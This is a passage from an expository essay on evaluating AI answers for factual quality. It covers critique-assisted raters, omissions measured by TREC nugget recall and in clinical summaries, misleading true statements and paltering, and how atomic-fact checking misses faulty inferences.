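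Another summary described measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles. One of the eight comments on it pointed out that the article never said a Navy ship was moving people away from virus hotspots. It was the only specific factual objection, and a rater judged it helpful. The model's own helpfulness score ranked it second, behind a comment that the last sentence was irrelevant.

The obvious way to miss fewer errors is to ask for more comments, and it works up to a point. In the earlier round mentioned above, raters reported 0.74 flaws per summary with no comments, 1.06 with four, and 1.31 with eight. But longer lists also contain more false objections. Suppose that each comment has a probability q of naming a particular error and a probability r of being invented, and that the comments are independent. Then with k comments

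probability that the list names the error = 1 − (1 − q)^k

expected number of invented flaws = r × k

If q is 0.1 and r is 0.3, going from four comments to eight raises the chance of naming the error from 34% to 57%, and the expected number of invented flaws from 1.2 to 2.4. As more comments are added, the chance of naming the error levels off, while the expected number of invented flaws keeps growing in proportion to the number of comments. Real comments often repeat each other, as the five about spelling do, so the chance of naming the error probably levels off sooner than this.

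Raters reject some of the invented flaws, but not all. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered valid 73% of the flaws that unaided raters reported and 71% of those that raters with critiques reported. The share hardly changed, but raters with critiques reported more flaws overall. Based on the published averages, invalid flaws rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary, and valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

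McAleese and colleagues turned this trade-off into a setting that a developer can adjust. Their program generates 28 candidate critiques for each answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + λ × number of passages the critique comments on

In CriticGPT, a larger λ (lambda) selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more invented or trivial ones. The researchers do not know which value produces the best labels, because finding out would require collecting a full set of training data at each setting. For the same completeness, teams of a contractor and CriticGPT reported fewer spurious problems than the model alone did at any setting.

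Experts value individual comments from newer models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with spotting numbers in the wrong order, which had produced a physiologically impossible value. Another thought an AI reviewer had missed the point of a paper whose goal may have been to achieve similar accuracy with less computation.

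### Falsehoods and omissions

None of these experiments shows whether critiques help raters more with false statements or with omissions. Saunders and colleagues come closest, because their raters sorted each flaw they reported by type. Comments led to a large increase in reports of missing information and a modest increase in reports of wrong information, but most of the model's comments were about missing information. These counts also don't give catch rates, because the number of flaws of each type in the summaries is unknown. The seeded errors included both false statements and omissions, so a catch rate could have been calculated for each, but the 27% and 45% figures combine the two types.

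The results from Litvak seem to show the opposite, since the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions from the papers. The systems may have found other deletions, so this is not a catch rate for omissions either. One likely reason for the difference is that the critic in the summary experiment had the full passage to compare the summary with, and the question indicated which parts of the passage mattered. An automatic reviewer that reads a paper with a paragraph missing has no copy of the original. Likewise, a critic with the trial report could point out that the invented drug answer leaves out liver damage, but with only the answer, it could do little more than ask about side effects in general.

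Comments about omissions are also easy to invent and slow to check. *PremiseCheck* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who complains that a paper lacks a baseline comparison, although the paper reports it. A rater can often reject a comment that a statement is false by checking one sentence and its source, but has to find the supposedly missing material to reject a complaint about an omission, and has to read the whole text to accept one safely.

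## Information the answer leaves out

Like raters who check claims one at a time, the usual score for factual quality takes no account of omissions. Researchers call it factual precision:

factual precision = correct claims ÷ claims made

A missing warning is neither a correct claim nor a false one, so it changes neither number. Counting omissions takes a second list, of what the answer should have contained, and a second score:

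recall = key points the answer contains ÷ key points it should contain

The invented drug answer shows how far precision and recall can differ. Suppose it contained only its first three claims: the two relapse rates and the one-third reduction in relapses. All three are true, so precision is 100%. Suppose also that a doctor decides a patient needs three facts to choose: the relapse rate with the drug, the rate without it, and the 5% of patients who suffered liver damage. The answer contains two of them, so recall is 67%. The missing fact matters because, for every 100 patients who take it, the drug spares about six a relapse and damages the livers of about five (if hardly anyone on placebo suffers such damage).

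If the answer also mentioned the liver damage, recall would rise to 100% and precision would stay at 100%, with four correct claims out of four. If it mentioned the damage but gave the wrong percentage, precision would drop to 75%. A developer who compares systems by precision alone therefore has reason to prefer one that says less. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, an early test on intensive-care records, found four invented statements in GPT-4's summaries and none in those by ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were less comprehensive. The researchers attribute this to the two models stating fewer facts and so having fewer chances to invent one.

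Recall can hide the problem too if it counts every key point equally. With ten key points, an answer that omits only the liver damage scores 90%, the same as one that omits only the year of the trial.

### How people and models make the second list

The best-documented lists come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared search systems for more than thirty years. Since 2024, one part of TREC has tested systems that search a collection of web pages and then write an answer of up to 400 words. The organizers call a key point a nugget, a term from a TREC evaluation of 2003. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the procedure:

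1. Several systems search the collection for the same question. NIST's assessors grade passages from the combined results, called the pool, for relevance.
2. GPT-4o reads the relevant passages in batches and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
3. An assessor edits this draft with the relevant passages at hand, and may add, delete or combine nuggets.
4. Each nugget gets one of two weights. "Vital" means that a good answer must contain it, and "okay" means that it is worth having but not essential.
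5. The same assessor reads every answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. Partially supported nuggets and "okay" nuggets earn no credit. The assessors do a kind of assisted verification, with help from the model's draft, but they start from the list of nuggets and look for each one in the answer.

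### What the answers left out

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), a later paper by the same group, covers 36 questions from 2024 for which assessors had edited the draft list of nuggets. The edited lists averaged 14 nuggets. Assessors compared each nugget with each system's answer, and in 57.9% of these comparisons the answer did not even partly support the nugget.

In 2025 the questions were longer and had several parts. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that the best of the 20 sets of answers that assessors matched to nuggets by hand fully covered only 39% of the vital nuggets, averaged over 22 questions. For 17 questions, assessors also judged whether the first document cited for a sentence supported it. Full support earned one point and partial support half a point. This support score measures how well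 the cited documents back up the answers. It differs from factual precision because a true sentence with a bad citation scores zero. The table shows six of the 20 sets.

| Set of answers | Support for cited sentences | Vital nuggets included | Subtopics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 84% | 6% | 16% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 79% | 19% | 40% |
| auto_plan | 45% | 29% | 62% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 37% | 65% |
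| Kun-Third | 36% | 39% | 70% |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 11% | 9% | 24% |

The set with the best-supported sentences included the fewest vital nuggets, so ranking these systems by support alone would put the least complete one first. Of the 20 sets, four had a support score above 50%, and none of those included more than 21% of the vital nuggets. This isn't a strict trade-off, because a system can do badly on both, as the one in the last row did.

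The results in the last column look better because it uses a looser rule. Each question has a few subtopics, and an answer covers a subtopic if it fully supports just one of the nuggets under it. If "side effects" were a subtopic of the drug question, an answer that mentioned headaches would cover it even if it didn't mention the liver.

Omissions also look rarer when a model does the matching. Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to match the same edited nuggets to the same answers, and all 20 sets of answers scored higher than they had with human assessors. Kun-Third, for example, rose from 39% to 48%. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been slightly stricter than the assessors, so the direction of the error can change with the model and the prompt.

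### Facts missing from both lists

A fact can be missing from the second list too, and then nobody counts its absence. The pool is the first place this can happen. If no search system finds the report on liver damage, the assessors never see it, no nugget covers it, and an answer without it can still score 100%. The answers are likely to miss the same facts as the list, because the systems that write the answers depend on similar searches.

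Assessors can also exclude a fact when they grade the passages. Pradeep and colleagues trace the whole procedure for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, which carried enslaved people from Africa to the Americas. One retrieved passage mentions that merchants opened new routes to avoid rulers who refused to cooperate. An assessor graded the passage irrelevant, so GPT-4o did not use it for the draft that went to the editor. The grade is defensible, since the question asks how rulers contributed. But none of the published lists for this question, before or after editing, mentions that any rulers refused. The sample answer that Pradeep and colleagues print therefore gets no credit for mentioning the refusals, and an answer that implied every ruler took part would lose no credit.

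The drafting step also filters information, because its prompt limits GPT-4o to 30 nuggets and favors those with "more interesting information". A routine side effect may well be less interesting than the trial's main result, so GPT-4o could omit it.

The human editor could repair all of this, but an editor given a draft tends to revise what is there rather than add to it. For the question about African rulers, the edited list has 18 nuggets, and 17 of them correspond to something in the published draft. The editor split "war captives, criminals, and debtors" into three nuggets, separated wealth from power, and removed some near-duplicates. The one nugget without a counterpart, about raids to capture more slaves, may come from the longer draft that editors received. One question proves little about editors in general. Editing took about an hour per question, which the researchers take as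 a sign of careful work. It probably was careful, but an editor could spend an hour rewording 30 items and still add hardly any.

*The Great Nugget Recall* offers some indirect evidence. For 20 other questions, assessors wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. The researchers compared how systems ranked under each kind of human-made list with how they ranked under a fully automatic procedure. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.89 for the edited lists and 0.73 for the lists written from scratch. Part of the gap comes from the smaller number of questions, since tau for the edited lists drops to 0.83 with only 20 questions. The researchers suggest that the rest may be due to anchoring, meaning that seeing the model's draft made the editors' lists more like it.

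The answers also missed 62.9% of the nuggets that people wrote unaided, compared with 57.9% of those that people edited from model drafts. This could be because models draft the same points they would put in an answer, but the two groups of nuggets came from different questions, and those in the unaided group may just have been harder.

Psychologists describe the more general problem as the feature-positive effect (the tendency to learn more easily from what is present than from what is absent) or omission neglect (insensitivity to missing information). Either could affect an editor who reads a draft or a rater who reads a fluent answer, but the TREC papers don't test for them, and anchoring on a draft is a somewhat different mechanism. Researchers could test for omissions directly by deleting known vital points from a draft and counting how many the editors restored.

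A fact on the list can still be left out of the score if its weight is too low. Editing reduced the number of vital nuggets about African rulers from 11 to 6. The sale of war captives, criminals and debtors went from vital to okay, while the rulers' alliances with European traders went from okay to vital. The sample answer fully supports 1 of 6 vital nuggets (17%) with the edited list and human matching, compared with 4 of 9 (44%) with an automatic list and automatic matching. If an editor marked liver damage "okay", an answer's strict vital recall would be the same whether or not it mentioned liver damage.

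### Omissions in medical summaries

Omissions are easier to count when the text is a summary, because the original document can serve as the second list. In Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, the same pair of measures applies to clinical notes that a model has broken into short facts:

fact precision = facts that follow from the note ÷ all facts listed

fact recall = sentences of the note that follow from the facts ÷ all sentences in the note

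The researchers also use a version of recall that gives more weight to sentences with more facts. The weight does not depend on importance, so a long sentence about a patient's journey to hospital could outweigh a short one about a penicillin allergy.

Their results reveal another way to lose information. Some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others, and the smaller open models often left out key clinical details. In one example, all four models dropped the fact that a radiologist had compared the image with an earlier one. When raters work from such a list, they may never see a claim that *is* in the text, and if that claim is false, the error survives. (Most of the labels in this dataset come from GPT-4o, with clinical experts labelling a sample.)

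Human counts suggest that omissions are at least as common as inventions. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the study's hallucination rate as 1.47% and its omission rate as 3.45%. These rates are only roughly comparable, because inventions can be counted as a share of the sentences in the AI's note, while the omission rate has to depend on some count of what the note could have included. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

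The difference is much larger when a model has to give advice, not just summarize. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, a blinded evaluation of five systems on 50 cancer cases, found invented or unsupported information in 3.3% to 10% of each system's responses. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest rate, 3.3%, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have passed nearly all of its responses. But only 8% of them were rated completely comprehensive, and another 28% mostly comprehensive. The remaining 64% were partly comprehensive or incomplete.

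A system can invent less without leaving more out. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, on stroke care, compares single models with a set-up in which several model agents share the work. With several agents, the hallucination rate fell from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Developers can see that kind of improvement only if they count hallucinations and omissions separately.

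Some clinical omissions pose little danger. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in summaries of 100 hospital visits, but the individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. It also found signs that the types of error vary between parts of a summary, which could help reviewers decide where to look for missing information.

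An original document can itself be missing information. If a doctor never asked about allergies, a summary of the consultation can have perfect recall and still lack something that the next doctor needs.

### News answers without enough context

Researchers can also ask raters directly whether something is missing, without giving them a list. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One question was whether the answer gave a non-expert enough context, or enough of the relevant perspectives, to understand it. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know.

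Significant problems with context appeared in 14% of the answers. Copilot had the highest rate, at 23%, while the other three assistants were each around 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed Copilot's higher rate to its answers being the shortest. Significant problems with accuracy (20%) and sources (31%) were more common.

Several of the omissions would be hard to find by checking claims. An Italian journalist asked Copilot about the recovery of the *Bayesian*, a sunken superyacht. The answer did not mention that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier, which had considerably delayed the work. A rater who looked up each statement in the answer might happen to find the accident, but would have no box to record it in. The journalist, however, already knew the story and had a form that asked about context. In another case, Copilot used an article about a radio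 debate on China's exports and reported only one of the two opposing views.

The 14% excludes any missing context that the journalists did not notice. It includes some answers in which a missing detail made one true sentence misleading, which is a separate kind of error. The journalists may also have applied different standards. The share of answers with significant context problems ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. The EBU warns that the study was not designed for such comparisons, since the broadcasters worked in different languages and each rated only about 120 of these answers, but it lists differences in how journalists applied the scale as a likely cause of the variation.

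### When a gap is an error

One might object that if every omission counted as an error, every answer would fail and the count would be useless. A 400-word answer about sport and society, for example, leaves out almost everything known about sport.

Missing information usually counts as an omission only relative to a question and to what the reader has to decide. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts missing information as an omission only if the reference text contains it and the patient needs it for safe and effective care. TREC uses the label "vital" for the same purpose. For a reader with a decision to make, a missing item can matter as much as a false one. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, notes that leaving out a contraindication (a reason why a patient must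 not take a drug) may do as much harm as making something up.

This reply deals with the clear cases, but someone still has to decide what a reader needs, and people disagree about that. The study of discharge instructions gave no estimate of how common omissions were, because possible errors proved too hard to label reliably. Readers with the same question can also need different facts. A patient who has had hepatitis needs to know that a drug can harm the liver even if this happens to one person in a thousand, whereas another patient might reasonably ignore a risk that small. If raters are told only to judge whether an answer is complete, each has to imagine a reader, and two careful raters can give opposite labels without either being wrong.

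## True statements that mislead

A true sentence can mislead when the answer leaves out a related fact. Suppose the invented drug answer said only, "The drug cuts relapse by a third." A rater could confirm this sentence against the trial report, but a patient could still expect a much larger benefit than the actual six fewer relapses per hundred people. Raters can judge most omissions only against the whole question, but they can trace this kind to a particular sentence.

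### What readers infer

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people convey more than their words literally mean. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes telling the truth, giving enough information, staying relevant and being clear. If the literal meaning seems to fall short of that, listeners work out what else the speaker must mean. In one of his examples, a teacher writing a reference for a former pupil who wants a job in philosophy mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the pupil is bad at philosophy, because a teacher who had anything good to say about the pupil's philosophy would have said it.

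Grice also pointed out that a speaker can withdraw an implied conclusion without contradiction, which gives raters a rough test. A speaker can say "The drug cuts relapse by a third, but that is only six patients in a hundred," so the suggestion that the drug makes a big difference is only implied. "Hospital admissions fell by a third, but they did not fall by a third" is a contradiction, so the claim about admissions is part of the literal meaning and a rater can mark it as false.

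Some misreadings are simple misunderstandings rather than inferences of the kind Grice described, as when a patient takes "a third" to mean 33 people in every hundred. But a patient who understands the figure correctly may still infer that the benefit is large, since otherwise there would be little point in mentioning it.

Paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested its effect on 80 students, who each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyers all worked for the researchers and secretly planned commercial development. When the students asked about their plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others gave true but evasive answers, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

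| Buyer's answer | Students who believed the plan was commercial | Average price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant. Students trusted the buyer about equally in all three groups until they learned the truth, so the evasive answers apparently did not make them suspicious. Checking the answer wouldn't have helped, because the students already knew that the buyer's firm built housing and a search would only have confirmed it.

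(Other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, have faced allegations of falsified data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors state that she took part only in collecting a survey of executives, which is separate from the experiments described here. The fourth does not know.)

Paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to deceive, but true statements can also mislead when no one intends them to. A person who reads an AI system's answer can draw the same false conclusion in either case.

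### Common forms

A relative figure can mislead when the absolute one is missing:

relative reduction = (risk without the drug − risk with it) ÷ risk without it

absolute reduction = risk without the drug − risk with it

In the invented trial, relapse falls from 18% to 12%. It is true that the treatment "cuts relapse by a third", and the absolute reduction is six percentage points, so doctors have to treat about 17 patients to spare one of them a relapse (1 ÷ 0.06). The same claim would be true if relapse had fallen from 0.18% to 0.12%, but doctors would then have to treat about 1,700 patients to spare one a relapse.

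A speaker can also choose a flattering baseline. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who takes credit for reducing the national debt by 15% after it rose 20% earlier in the same term. A debt that started at 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, still higher than when the politician took office. The choice of period can mislead in a similar way. In one of Rogers and colleagues' scenarios, a company expects flat sales next year, and a negotiator asked about next year replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

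Selected examples mislead when they are not typical. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems, and the seller replies that it started without trouble last week at −5 °F (about −21 °C). That is true, but the car had failed to start twice in the past year and needed a mechanic both times.

Finally, a true detail can suggest a false cause. One claim in Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had indeed risen, but electricity rates had risen faster under the previous president, which makes Obama's policies a less likely explanation. A missing date can do the same. The boxer Wladimir Klitschko really did auction his Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children, but he did it in 2012. Someone who hears about it without the date may assume that he was responding to the war of 2022. (True events in the wrong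 order can also suggest a false cause, but then the order itself is an error.)

### When a search confirms the wording

Raters often catch a false statement because a page gives a different number or they can't find any support. A search on a misleading true statement turns up no such problem. A rater who looks up whether the drug cuts relapse by a third finds the trial report, does the division, and confirms the claim. If the rater's instructions are only to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, the rater has no reason to open another page. Jain and colleagues' assistant also stops searching once it can judge every claim, and one matching page is enough to judge this one.

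Searching longer may not help, because the query determines which facts come up. A search for utility bills under Obama will mostly find prices from his presidency. The rater will look for the comparison with earlier years only if they are already suspicious enough of the claim to wonder whether bills were rising before he took office.

Claim decomposition can make the problem worse. In the full invented answer, the figures of 12% and 18% come just before "cuts relapse by a third", so an attentive reader could work out the real size of the benefit. A rater working from a list may confirm the three claims separately without comparing them. A claim can also look misleading on the list even though the next sentence of the answer gave the missing context.

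### Checking the implied message

One way to catch these statements is to write down the implied message and check that too. Tang, Wang and Tung built an automatic system, TRACER, to do this, and a benchmark, PolitiFact-Hidden, to test it. No human raters used the system.

The benchmark contains 14,994 claims from PolitiFact, an American organization that rates political statements on a six-point scale. PolitiFact gives its top rating only to claims that are accurate and complete. The researchers kept that rating as "True", merged "Mostly True" and "Half-True" into one half-true class, and combined the three lowest ratings as "False". About a third of the claims are in the half-true class.

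The evidence comes from PolitiFact's articles, without the paragraphs that explain the rating. GPT-4o-mini labelled each relevant sentence as presented evidence, which the claim already contains, or hidden evidence, which the claim omits. The researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 88%. The model also used PolitiFact's ruling to write the message that each claim was likely to convey.

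When TRACER checks a new claim, it does not see the ruling. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier separates the presented evidence from the hidden evidence.
2. A language model writes down the implied message.
3. The model lists assumptions that the message depends on. For each one, it considers whether the message would become less likely if the assumption were false. If so, TRACER looks for hidden evidence that supports or contradicts the assumption.
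4. The model reconsiders the original verdict in light of that evidence.

The researchers illustrate this with a politician who boasts of a 50-year low in unemployment and presents it as proof that the administration's economic policies work. Official statistics confirm a rate of 3.5%, so an ordinary checker labels the claim true. The implied message is that the economy is doing well in general. That message assumes, for instance, that the new jobs are good ones, and it would be less convincing if they were not. According to the hidden evidence, most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many people had given up looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. Both facts undermine the message, so TRACER changes the label to half-true. A third hidden fact, that hotels, restaurants and shops hired a lot of people, makes no difference. (This isn't a pure case of implied meaning,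 because the politician explicitly says that the policies work.)

TRACER needs another checker to produce the first verdict. The table shows how well some checkers identified half-true claims with and without TRACER. Precision is the share of "half-true" labels that were right, and recall is the share of half-true claims that the checker found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

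| Automatic checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 18.2% | 6.9% | 10.0 |
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step prompting with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2 |

The test set contains 406 half-true claims. HiSS identified about 154 of them on its own and about 271 with TRACER, but it also wrongly labeled more claims "half-true", about 219 compared with 133. When Tang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, TRACER raised the F1 of HiSS by 10 points, from 51.2 to 61.5, compared with 16 points with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

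ProgramFC and HiSS both break a claim into smaller parts and check each part. Used on their own, they found fewer half-true claims than simple step-by-step prompting did. This could be because the implied message usually belongs to the claim as a whole. But HiSS also ran on the older model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The third step matters because almost every claim leaves something out. When the researchers had TRACER treat all assumptions as equally important, F1 on half-true claims rose slightly to 61.2, but false positives lowered average F1 across the three labels from 65.7 to 61.7.

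The main reason to be cautious about these results is that a journalist had already found the hidden evidence. TRACER only had to decide whether a missing fact mattered, which is much easier than having to find the fact first. People also seem to find that decision fairly easy. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 people definitions of lying, paltering and staying silent, then described what was true in each case and what the speaker did. On average, participants recognized 2.58 of 3 cases of paltering and 2.65 of 3 lies.

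The test set is also unlike AI-written text. Only 93 of its 2,000 claims are true and 1,501 are false, so a program that called everything false would be right 75% of the time, compared with 81.9% for HiSS with TRACER. Most statements in an AI system's answer are true, so a developer would mainly want to know how often TRACER flags harmless ones, but 93 political claims are a small sample for estimating that. Merging "Mostly True" with "Half-True" also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a checker gets the same credit for flagging a claim that needs a small clarification as for flagging a seriously misleading one.

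### Finding the missing fact

Newer automatic systems search for the hidden evidence themselves. Tang, Zhang and colleagues built RADAR, in which language models debate a claim. A "Politician" makes the best case for it from the evidence, a "Scientist" looks for missing context, and a "Judge" gives the verdict. RADAR's F1 on half-true claims was 61.1 with all the PolitiFact evidence and 56.5 with 20 retrieved passages. FIRE, a checker that alternates between searching and verifying, scored 34.1 under the latter conditions.

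The search was still easier than a real one, because it covered only the benchmark's own collection of about 42,000 documents. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the open web, RADAR's F1 was only 23.8 on the closest equivalent label, which also covers claims with conflicting evidence. In a test on 150 PolitiFact claims, F1 on half-true claims was higher with more evidence, at 61.5 with 20 passages and 41.8 with one. A rater who sees only one or two selected quotations may also have difficulty recognizing half-true claims.

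RADAR's debates also show that noticing a problem doesn't always change the verdict. In one version, the models simply argued for and against the claim about Klitschko's medal. The critic objected that the sale came before the war and that linking the two was misleading, but the judge still ruled the claim true because it was factually accurate. In the version with the Politician and the Scientist, the judge ruled it half-true.

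But more criticism can also make results worse. In another test on 150 claims, adding a third debater left F1 on half-true claims at about 60 but lowered F1 on true claims from 46.8 to 30.0. Tang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR sometimes downgrades a true claim because of a minor objection.

Other coverage of the same event can supply facts that a news item omits. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OmiGraph, which compares a news item with similar articles from the preceding days. A language model infers why the item might leave out information found in the other articles, for example to play down a political motive. Adding OmiGraph to existing misinformation detectors raised F1 by an average of 5.4% on an English and a Chinese benchmark.

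*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes out the fact an article leaves out. One example is an article about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports from the time add that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. The system beat the best earlier detector of its kind by 2.6 points of average F1 in English and 2.8 in Chinese.

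Neither improvement shows how many misleading omissions the systems find. The benchmarks label whole news items as real or misinformation, and the misinformation includes plain fabrications. Both systems also search only articles published before the item, so they can't use context that emerges later.

### Whether raters should mark them

People who design rating tasks can reasonably disagree about whether to count a misleading true statement as a factual error. The main argument for judging only literal truth is that other people can reproduce the label, because it is easier to repeat a calculation than a guess about what other people will think. Two raters with the same trial report can both confirm that relapse fell by a third. Whether the sentence misleads depends on the reader, since a doctor would probably ask for the absolute figures and a patient might not. Fact-checkers' own professional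 code requires them to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check, as Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking.

None of the studies named here measured how often raters agree that a true statement is misleading, but related results give some reason to worry that they disagree. The EBU's journalists probably applied different standards when they judged whether AI answers had enough context. Thomson and Reiter's raters also often disagreed about context errors, though mostly because one of them had overlooked the error. Better assistance could make such oversights less common.

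Raters may also mark harmless true statements as misleading. Suppose that 5 in every 100 true statements are misleading, and that raters mark 70% of those and 10% of the others. For every 100 true statements, they would mark 3.5 misleading ones and 9.5 harmless ones. Training a system on these labels might teach it to add unnecessary caveats.

But fact-checking is meant to keep people from believing false things, and in the land negotiation paltering distorted people's beliefs nearly as much as lying did. If the gold labels record only literal truth, a system that gives misleading answers can score as well as one that informs people properly. Readers also may not accept literal truth as an excuse. In a second experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 155 people to imagine that they had negotiated with such a buyer and later learned the truth. Participants rated how unethical the buyer's answer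 was on a seven-point scale. The misleading true answer averaged 4.3 and the lie 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance, while the honest answer averaged 3.2. In a later experiment, participants judged paltering more harshly when it was a reply to a direct question, as most chatbot answers are.

Literal labels are also less reproducible than they seem. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a claim can't be checked until someone specifies details such as the time period, the population and the measure. "Unemployment is at its lowest in half a century" might be true of the official rate and false of a rate that includes people who have stopped looking for work. Two careful raters who choose different measures can give opposite labels, and true statements often mislead because of the measure chosen.

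Professional fact-checkers already use a single rating to judge whether a claim is accurate and whether it misleads. PolitiFact, for example, requires a "True" claim to be complete as well as accurate. But Kekatos and colleagues note that each organization has its own scale and that there is no agreed way to convert between them. Developers who use verdicts from several organizations as gold labels therefore have to decide for themselves how to label misleading claims.

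It would probably be better to record two labels, one for the literal statement and one for the conclusion a reader is likely to draw from it. The first would stay as reproducible as it is now, and raters would disagree mainly about what readers conclude, which researchers can test. Tang, Wang and Tung did not test whether readers came away with the implied message. Their two human annotators checked whether the model's version of it was clear, specific, implicit and compatible with the claim. Rogers and colleagues asked the sellers what they thought the buyer would do with the land. Similarly, a researcher could show people the sentence about relapse and ask how many patients in a hundred the drug helps. This would cost more than asking one rater for a label, but the share of people who answered "33" would directly measure how misleading the sentence is.

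## Faulty reasoning between correct facts

A misleading true statement leads readers to draw a false conclusion themselves, whereas an inference error puts the false conclusion in the text. An example is "Hospital admissions therefore fell by a third" in the invented drug answer. A rater who reads the whole answer could mark that sentence as false, but claim decomposition can remove the faulty step before anyone checks it.

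### Split, check, average

Many automatic checkers of long answers follow the same procedure, and some tasks for human raters do too:

1. Split the answer into atomic facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the drug".
3. Find evidence for each fact.
4. Judge each fact against its evidence, and give it 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 if not.
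5. Average the results.

For an answer with n atomic facts, whose judgments are s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

score = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

This is factual precision with atomic facts as the claims. The best-known version is FActScore, a metric from 2023.

Each judgment depends on one fact and its evidence, and the score is a sum of these judgments, so the order of the facts doesn't affect it. Two answers that split into the same facts get the same score, even if one has "because" where the other has "although". Faulty reasoning can lower the score only if the splitter keeps the reasoning in one of the facts.

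People and models split text into facts differently. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) had two people independently split three German administrative documents, and had several language models split a larger set. Agreement varied widely, even though the guidelines were detailed. The annotators differed on how finely to divide joined statements ("The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two) and on whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. The models, which are now a few generations old, often merged separate facts or dropped conditions. The study is small and did not measure missed errors, but it suggests that splitting is least reliable around words like "if" and "and".

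### What happens to the "therefore"

The first three sentences of the invented drug answer might produce this list:

- 12% of patients on the drug relapsed.
- 18% of patients on placebo relapsed.
- The drug cuts relapse by a third.
- Hospital admissions fell by a third.

The first three of the four facts are true. The trial did not count admissions, so a strict checker finds no support for the fourth, and the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. A careless checker may accept the trial's relapse figures as support, which raises the score to 100%.

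Suppose that admissions really did fall by a third, because hospitals had started to treat more patients at home. Then all four facts are true, and even a perfect checker gives the answer 100%. The only false part is the "therefore", which isn't on the list of facts being checked, so better evidence can't fix this. Claim decomposition can expose a false conclusion that is itself a checkable claim, but it can expose a false link between two true claims only if someone writes the link down.

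Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give a more absurd example: the population of Tokyo is about 14 million because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both halves are true, so the sentence would score 100%. Chiang and Lee did not test errors of this kind and wrote that earlier work had not either.

One solution is to list the link between facts as a fact of its own. Niwa and colleagues instruct their splitting model to restore relations of time, cause and comparison. The list for the drug answer could then include a fifth fact, "Admissions fell because relapses fell", and the score would drop from 100% to 80%. But averaging still makes the error look small. In an answer with 30 other facts, all true, one false link would lower the score only to 97%, as would one wrong birth year.

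### Two men named Dick Hanley

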